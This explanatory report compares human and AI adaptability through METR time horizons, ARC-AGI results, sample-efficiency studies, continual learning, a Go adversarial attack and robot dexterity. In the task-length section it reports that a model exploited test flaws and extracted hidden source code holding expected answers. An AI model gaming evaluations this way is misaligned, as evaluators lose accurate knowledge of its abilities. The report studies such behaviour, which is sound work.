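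*Duplication* gives every copy of a model the skills of the original, whereas a surgeon's child has to learn surgery from scratch. *Shared memory* also lets each copy benefit from examples it never saw. During training, many copies of a model can work on different examples at the same time. Software then averages the adjustments computed from the examples and applies the result to all the copies. This works only between copies with matching weights, and developers usually leave the weights fixed once a model is in use.

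These advantages multiply the abilities a machine already has but don't supply missing ones. If a model misunderstands a situation, a thousand copies of it will probably misunderstand it in the same way. But once one model acquires a skill, every copy can have it, so machines gain a missing ability much more abruptly than people, who would each have to learn it.

### Task length

METR's way of measuring the gap is to ask how long a task an AI agent can handle, where the length is the time a human expert needs. Its staff pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, run the agent six times on each, and fit a curve to the results:

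P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the agent's *50 per cent time horizon*. The 80 per cent horizon is h/4^(1/b). With b = 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours. Both horizons are measured in human time, not in how long an agent can work unattended.

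*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In January 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. That month the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave 24 hours as her median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year. Within two months METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.5's successor, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative.

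She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks are that long, and people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the times for the other 26 were estimates. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating by models has made the measurements harder to trust. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had examined with the same software. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depends heavily on how one counts such runs.

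The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger human testers, a possible bias that remains untested.

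The narrow range of tasks matters more for the human lead. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. The human testers were also new to each problem, and an employee who already knew it might need far less time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential growth there, but from very different starting levels, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several powers of ten.

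*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from November 2026, tried to fill some of these gaps with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, the test designs had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. On this evidence, models still lag behind people in this kind of judgement, but the gap is narrowing.

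### The Epoch index and the speed of progress

A broader measure gives similar results. The research group Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so doing well on hard tests raises a model's score more. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that the top score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that training. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026.

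Each doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five points. At fourteen points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which fits METR's own measurements reasonably well. Both measures rely largely on tasks with answers that are easy to check, which makes their agreement less impressive.

Progress may be speeding up because models now help to develop their successors. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that scores on the company's version of the index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that the use of AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations, including that the index may exaggerate real improvement and that the earlier growth may have been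 unusually slow. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Reliability on real work

The strongest evidence against a quick catch-up comes from inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff gave to agents to estimate how long a task agents can complete 80 per cent of the time. This horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times too high for OpenAI's work. In September, Naam had concluded from OpenAI's first figures that its horizon was stuck near 15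 minutes. He now accepts that it grew between June and October, though far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI describes the same period as one of rapid improvement. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours or four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to those rates shows how both accounts can be right.

| 2026 | Success, 2–4 hour tasks | Success, 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
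|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | about 2¼ hours | about 16 minutes |

Two points barely determine a curve, and the 80 per cent values lie well outside the range of the data, so the minutes are only illustrative. They suggest that agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a training run to 25 per cent of attempts to write code for running models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

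Dependability matters for any plan with many steps. An agent that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will complete ten steps in a row about 11 per cent of the time. If it can recognise its failures and try again, it will do much better. This is one reason progress has been fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

Naam's figures show a large gap but don't establish that it will last. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take less than two years at one doubling every four months. Naam argues that reliability on real work has not been doubling at that rate, but the data cover less than a year, which is too short a period to tell whether it will start to.

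### Forecasts of general AI

Forecasts vary widely, partly because people answer different questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from autumn 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. In the 2023 survey, the equivalent date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two answers should be close together, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

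Those answers predate reasoning models, and some people closer to the work now expect much earlier dates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found it plausible that the company's research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has suggested that people may come to date the creation of AGI to his company's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test, but that the test's organisers said even a perfect score would not prove that AGI had been achieved.

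Forecasters have erred in both directions. Cotra's estimate for 2026 proved too low within weeks. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, depicted models completing months-long software tasks by late 2026, and Naam finds that it overstates the length of real research tasks more than a hundredfold. Much of the disagreement is about whether success on tidy tasks carries over to untidy ones, which 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* counts among the four biggest open questions in the field. The experiments on this question are still rather odd, including one in which AI managers run a real café and a shop and deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own.

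## Adaptability: learning unfamiliar tasks

The argument from adaptability depends on whether a machine's skill carries over from tasks it has practised to tasks it has not. To find out, testers have to give the machine new tasks and record how much experience it needs before it does well. A difficult exam is not enough, because a machine may pass it after an enormous amount of preparation.

### Skill and adaptability

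François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, built a definition of intelligence around this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined the intelligence of a system as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over some range of tasks. The definition takes account of the system's *priors* (what it knew before it started), its experience, and how far each task departs from what that experience covered. Without its various weightings, his formula is an average over tasks of

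D / (P + E).

Here D is the difficulty of generalising to the task, P is the amount of relevant prior knowledge, and E is the experience the system needs to reach a given level of skill. Suppose two learners each start with one unit of prior knowledge and end up equally good at the same task, but one needs 9 units of experience and the other 99. The first scores D/10 and the second D/100, so the first is ten times as intelligent by this measure, although both would get the same exam result. Chollet defines all three quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. No general method can find those lengths, so practical tests only approximate the formula.

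Skill alone doesn't show adaptability, because prior knowledge and experience can substitute for adaptability. Chollet argues that with an unlimited supply of either, engineers can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but can hardly generalise. In an extreme case, a program that stores a table of every exam question and its answer would get full marks on the exam but fail on any question outside the table.

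*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, doubts that this kind of efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence. The objection matters little here because Chollet's measure is close to what people mean by adaptability, whether or not it also captures intelligence.

### A puzzle with coloured grids

Along with the definition, Chollet released a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

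In a simple puzzle of this kind, the first example might show a black grid with a red shape of six cells at the far left, a blue shape of four cells and a green shape of three. Only the red shape remains in the output. The rule could be "keep the red shape", "keep the shape furthest to the left" or "keep the biggest shape". In the second example, a blue shape of five cells sits between a red shape of two cells on its left and a yellow shape of three on its right. The output keeps only the blue shape, which rules out the first two ideas. "Keep the biggest shape" still fits, but so does "keep the most common colour". The third example has two separate blue shapes of four cells each and a yellow shape of six, and the output keeps only the yellow one. Blue was the most common colour, with eight cells, so that rule is wrong and "keep the biggest shape" remains. The test grid contains an orange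 shape of seven cells and three blue shapes of three cells each. The answer is to keep the orange shape and black out the rest, although nothing in the examples was orange.

The solver only needs to know that touching cells of one colour form an object and that objects have sizes. The puzzles rely on such basic notions about objects, space and number, which children acquire early. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers to old puzzles don't help, and three examples are far too few for ordinary training.

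People spend about 30 seconds on average on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The paper is by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. Machines did poorly on the puzzles for years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The best contest entry in 2025 solved 24 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen's winning system solved 91.25 per cent and four teams passed 85, according to her organisation's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

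High scores on these puzzles may exaggerate how well the machines adapt. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it presented the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or explaining which number meant which colour. In its written reasoning, the model still treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data had included a lot of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. That much practice means a large E in Chollet's formula, so a good score is weaker evidence of adaptability.

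### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to make this kind of preparation harder. It consists of 135 small games that the foundation's studio designed, 25 of them public and the rest hidden. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but players have to discover that. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They made the first level of each game easy, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

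The score depends on how many moves the player makes, including those spent on finding out how the game works. For each completed level it is

(h/a)²,

where a is the number of moves the machine took and h is the human baseline. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. There is a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 4 : 5 for a game with five levels. Only moves that affect the game count, so a machine can reason for as long as it likes between them.

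To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level. The common claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline h is now the median number of moves among the people who completed the level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the baseline was stricter at launch, when it used the second-best of the ten.

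Under the revised baseline, the best model in March was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5 per cent. A player would score about the same by finishing the first level at human pace in four of the 55 games used to test commercial models, and completing no other levels. Progress was slow until the summer, when scores rose steeply. Before that, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

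| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report on the results the foundation announced on 4 December. They are less certain than the September figures, which the foundation published with a full breakdown. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than three weeks before the December announcement, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

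### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A *harness* is the software that shows a model the state of the game and carries out the move it picks. The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the same day. The two tests used the same model weights but differed in what information the model could retain between moves.

With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. It loses its reasoning after each move and has to work out again anything it didn't write down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and, when the record grows too long, replaces older parts with a summary, a step known as compaction.

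The 62.7 per cent is therefore the right number for comparing Astra with its rivals, because the test conditions are the same for every company's models. The 99.9 per cent, which Astra scored when it kept its reasoning from one move to the next, is arguably the fairer number to compare with a human score, because people in the testing centre did not forget their reasoning after every move. It is also the best of six settings, although the other five all scored between 96.7 and 98.6 per cent. On these games, memory made more difference than extra thinking at each move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even the lowest of the six scores, with reasoning effort set to "none", beat the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points.

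TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, as many reports did, including its own. Sol's score comes from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. OpenAI had already shown how much the set-up matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where Sol reached 38.3 per cent with retained reasoning and compaction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with the 7.8 per cent, but that would be nearly a fivefold rise. OpenAI's "tripled" fits better with the 13.3 per cent that Sol had scored on the public games, so the 38.3 per cent is probably also a score on the public games, which are easier.

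Some harnesses supply much more than memory. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software written with ARC in mind, because it may contain the designer's solution to the problem. In the foundation's early tests, for example, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game, but left it at 0 on another public game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. People devised this procedure, so the scores partly measure their ability as well as the models'. The scores are also self-reported and cover only the public games.

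Astra's result with the Provider Adapter involved no such procedure for ARC. At maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra kept notes on each game in its own compact shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules and the planned order of moves. ARC Prize found that once the best models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, it had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

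This is strong evidence against the "not yet" version of the adaptability claim, but only for a narrow kind of task. The games are small, they respond the same way every time, and each has a definite way to win. The foundation gives these limits as its reason for not calling Astra AGI. The "at a higher cost" version still held in September. The best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation had paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

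### Were the games really unfamiliar?

Counting moves measures the experience a player gains during the game, but not what it learned beforehand. The format became public in the spring, so a company could have trained later models on thousands of imitations of the games. Outsiders cannot check this because they cannot inspect the companies' training data.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence of this. The researcher Guanghan Ning runs a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did no better than two other models that it had beaten by a wide margin on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern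 fits training on games of the same genre. The pattern doesn't prove that Anthropic trained Opus 5 this way, and it isn't evidence about Astra, but a model that can state the rules before its first move is relying on earlier experience.

Other evidence suggests that the early scores understated models' adaptability. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games in text, keeping the logic as close as possible but replacing the grids with short strings of characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the official test in March, cleared every level of all five. People did not need fewer steps than the model. Much of its trouble on the official test may therefore have been with space and vision rather than with discovering rules. However, the rebuilt games are not exactly equivalent, since some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature, and five public games are a small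 sample. The Duke result also shows that a model can read the grid well enough to win at least one game, given the right strategy.

Contest entries, which run without internet access, are easier to interpret because they are openly built for the puzzles. The best entry in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest, by Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent. Faisal also mentions a model of only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Such a small model can hardly contain much general knowledge, so a narrowly specialised system can solve at least part of the test.

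### How much experience a machine needs

*Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Researchers used to illustrate humans' lead in sample efficiency with Atari video games. "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" (2017), by the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues, discussed DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned dozens of these games from the screen image. DQN played each game for about 924 hours, while the professional tester it competed with played for about two. On Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo while hopping across ice floes, DQN still scored less than a tenth as much as the tester.

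That gap closed within a few years. EfficientZero, which researchers at Tsinghua University and Berkeley presented in 2021, played each of 26 Atari games for about two hours, and its median score was higher than the human one. It learned to predict what would happen after each move, so it could practise using its predictions instead of the game. But it learned every game from scratch, whereas a person starts a new game already knowing, for example, what a ladder is.

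People still learn language from far fewer words than machines do. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a 12-year-old at the top of that range has heard about 84 million. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or more than 100,000 times as many. In "Bridging the data gap between children and large language models" (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank put the usual gap at a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

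Frank listed several possible explanations, one of which is that children do not start from nothing. Evolution may have supplied ideas about objects, numbers and other people, in which case a model has to get from text what a baby partly inherits. But inheritance can explain only so much. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes, and it has to specify the liver as well as the brain. Evolution could have passed on a good way of learning, but not anything like the contents of a library. Engineers might also find a good way of learning.

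Another explanation is that children see, touch and take part in conversations. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that by the age of four a child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large model. By that measure children learn from more data than the model does, but most of those bytes are redundant, and blind children learn to talk without them. In a more direct test in 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one small child wore on his head. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. So a simple network can learn to connect some words to things from a fraction of one child's experience, although a toddler goes on to do much more with those words.

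Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words. On some of the tests, which mostly cover grammar, the first year's winning design beat models trained on trillions of words. In the second year, scores rose with the amount of computation used, and none of the entries that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own example models. Entrants had been running the same text through their models many times, so the third round, in 2025, limited them to ten passes. It also added a track in which a small model could learn by interacting with another model. The results suggest that a model can learn grammar from far less data than the big companies use, but they don't show that 100 million words are enough to train a model that can do a job.

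How fairly we can compare human and machine learning depends on what we take training to correspond to in humans. If it corresponds only to childhood, models learn much less efficiently than people do. If it also corresponds to evolution, the fairer comparison is how quickly a trained model learns a new task, and by that measure Astra has overtaken the typical human player in at least one kind of game. The second comparison matters more to anyone worried about AI takeover, because every copy of a model starts with the results of its training.

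### Learning that lasts

Unlike a person learning a new job, a model in use mostly does not improve from week to week. It can learn the rules of a game or the meaning of an invented word from its *context*, the text it is processing, which includes its instructions and the record of the session so far. Astra learned the ARC games this way. But the model's weights do not change, so it starts the next session without anything it learned in the last one.

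Developers work around this by saving notes that a model can look up later. In the winning paper of the 2026 ARC contest, Alexis Fox and colleagues give a model a complete history of what it has seen and done and let it search that history with code. Good notes can preserve facts and procedures, but they are less suited to skills that people cannot put into words, and the model has to find the right note each time.

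Changing the weights would be a more thorough solution. Some ARC contestants do this temporarily, by training a model on the examples in a puzzle before it answers. This technique, test-time training, helped raise the best contest score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5 per cent in 2024. *Continual learning* aims to make such changes permanent. The main obstacle is that a model's skills share the same weights, so teaching it a new skill may damage others, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

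In "Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues measured how much a model forgets when it learns new facts, and tested a partial remedy. After they taught a model new facts in the ordinary way, its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 89 per cent. They then gave the model a large table of memory slots. Each piece of text uses only a few slots, and the researchers changed only those most specific to the new facts. The model learned as much as before, but its score on the general knowledge test fell by only 11 per cent.

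"Self-Adapting Language Models" (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. The model then answered 47 per cent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, against 33.5 per cent when it trained on the passage itself. It still forgot earlier passages as it studied later ones. In "Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning" (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues changed a model's weights using what it learns from its context, by training it to answer questions without a worked example as well as it does with one. The model learned several skills one after another this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

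These results suggest that forgetting is a technical problem that researchers are gradually solving, not a permanent barrier. But learning in these experiments was still very different from learning on the job. The researchers chose the lessons and knew the right answers, while an employee has to notice what is worth remembering and often gets no clear feedback.

### The weakness in Go

A program that plays the board game Go very well can still lose repeatedly to the same tactic if it does not learn from its defeats. Such programs have been stronger than any human since about 2017. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. The new program won nearly every game against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo responded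 to the danger too late. KataGo had learned by playing millions of games against itself, and such rings were presumably too rare in those games for it to learn to judge them.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned it and in early 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a top program without help from a computer. A human professional would surely have become suspicious after the first few losses, but the program's weights were fixed, so it learned nothing from one game to the next.

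The case supports the view that people can beat a stronger machine by putting it in an unfamiliar situation, although it was another machine that found the weakness, by practising against KataGo as often as it needed to. In "Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?" (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried to remove the weakness by training on examples of the trick, training in repeated rounds against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with further variations on the ring.

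## Adaptability: bodies, hands and unfamiliar places

The argument from adaptability is more persuasive in the physical world than in puzzle games or Go, which don't require hands. A caretaker with no plan of the building can walk into a place she has never seen, follow the sound of dripping to a cupboard, feel behind a pipe for the loose joint, and stop the leak with a strip of rubber cut from an old bicycle tube. If machines can never do such work, AI systems will always need people to repair the power stations and data centres they run on.

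### Brooks on touch and walking

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay on his blog, Brooks argued that the robots now attracting billions of dollars will not learn to use their hands as skillfully as people do. He was criticizing companies such as Figure and Tesla, which want to sell human-shaped robots that can step into any manual job. Both planned to train them largely on video of people doing tasks.

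Brooks grants that learning from large amounts of data worked spectacularly for speech, images and text, but in each case engineers already had a good way to capture the right data. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs, cameras had long recorded scenes for people to view, and writing stores language. Nobody has a comparable technology to record, store and replay touch. A film of a hand shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or when an object starts to slip.

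The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks illustrates their importance with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can still see the match and feel the rest of her hand.

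Robots usually learn from people who steer them by remote control and feel almost nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who adds that these operators can do little with a robot's fingers except open and close them. Holson guesses from videos that the robots are accurate to 1–3 centimetres. This is enough to fold a towel, which explains why so many demonstrations involve laundry.

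Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that she could not find an object by feel in a bag she cannot see into. Another reader raised a more serious objection. Many researchers once thought a program could not master language without experience of the things words refer to, but language models did, which surprised Brooks, so robots might also manage without touch. However, language models learned from the vast amount of text on the internet, and there is no comparable record of hands at work. Brooks also accepts that sensors unlike human touch might be enough, and denies only that ordinary video is.

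Brooks is also concerned about safety. Most walking robots keep their balance by using powerful motors to make rapid corrections, and if one falls, its metal legs can swing hard into anyone nearby. The danger grows with size, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has 2³ = 8 times the mass, and Brooks expects the energy involved to rise at least as much. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. A commenter who appears to represent Agility Robotics, which makes a walking robot called Digit, replied that factories can keep such machines behind barriers for now, and called 24 months a conservative estimate for a version that can work safely beside people.

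Brooks's claim is limited to present methods. He thinks profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, but he expects that within fifteen years there will be plenty of capable robots that people call humanoids, even though many will have wheels and simple grippers. He has a commercial interest in the question because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

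### How a robot model works

Most of the new robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one that the American company Physical Intelligence built for household robots with two arms and a wheeled base. Its training and use go roughly like this:

1. The engineers start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, which can, for example, name the objects in a photograph of a kitchen.
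2. Operators steer robots through household tasks while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the commands.
3. The engineers convert the recorded commands into tokens, so that the model can learn to predict the next movement as a language model predicts the next word.
4. They add a smaller network, the *action expert*, which produces smoother movements more quickly.
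5. In use, the model receives an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" and first writes a smaller step for itself, such as "pick up the plate".
6. It then generates a short burst of movement for that step, looks at the new camera images, and repeats the process.

The commands go to the motors 50 times a second. Each has 18 or 19 numbers that set the arms, grippers, base and body height. Simple controllers carry them out, and no separate software plans a path or checks for collisions.

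The division between steps 5 and 6 can be written as

π(a, s | o, g) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, g).

Here π(x | y) is the probability the model gives to x given y as input, o is what the cameras and joint sensors report, g is the overall instruction, s is the smaller step and a is the burst of movement. The movement depends on the step but not directly on the overall instruction, so different kinds of data can improve the choice of step and the choice of movement. For example, web pages contain plenty of information about what belongs in a sink, but hardly any about how to move a gripper.

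The action expert learns to remove noise from recorded movements. The computer mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ω to get τa + (1 − τ)ω, where τ is between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict the difference between the noise and the movement. To produce a new movement, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps.

### Why robot data is scarce

Language models learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes and that companies could collect cheaply. Hardly anyone records the commands a robot would need to wash dishes. An operator controlling one robot remotely produces an hour of data per hour, and someone has to pay the operator and put everything back afterwards. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, roughly as long as a small child is awake in a month. By comparison, a person reading 250 words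 a minute would need more than 700 million hours to read Llama 3's training text.

Engineers fill the gap with data from other sources. In the first stage of π0.5's training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from such sources, including fixed robot arms, laboratory robots and the web. Simulation offers unlimited practice and works well for walking, but simulated cloth, friction and fingertips differ from real ones, so a skill learned in simulation may fail on a real robot. Video of people is plentiful, but it does not record forces, as Brooks complains, and it shows human hands instead of grippers.

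*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model two versions later in the series, which also learns from failures. Staff label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. In use, the robot always receives the labels "quality 5" and "no mistake", so the model reproduces the better behaviour even though it also trained on the worse. In a test on folding laundry, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving a model trained with the labels, but could make a model trained without the labels worse.

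### What the company's tests found

Physical Intelligence has tested its models in homes that were not in their training data, and the results are self-reported. It tested π0.5 in three real homes, where the tasks were to put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink. Each task had ten trials, scored by the share of steps the robot completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink counted as about 50 per cent. Black and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently, and present most of the results as charts.

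In another experiment, they trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct examples the same, and tested each version in unfamiliar mock homes. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one whose training had included the test homes. For these simple tidying tasks, training in enough different places made up for not having trained in the test homes.

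Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, using 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each. Across all their experiments, success rates were often above 90 per cent on tasks from the training data and 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They admit that with so much training data it is hard to say which tasks are truly new.

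Their most striking result involved a large two-armed industrial robot for which they had no recordings of laundry folding. The model folded shirts on it in 80 per cent of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with that robot either, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time by remote control. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the bigger arms, although operators of the smaller robots in its training data often tilted the gripper. The model did adapt, but the operators had to work through a clumsy machine and could easily have folded a shirt with their own hands.

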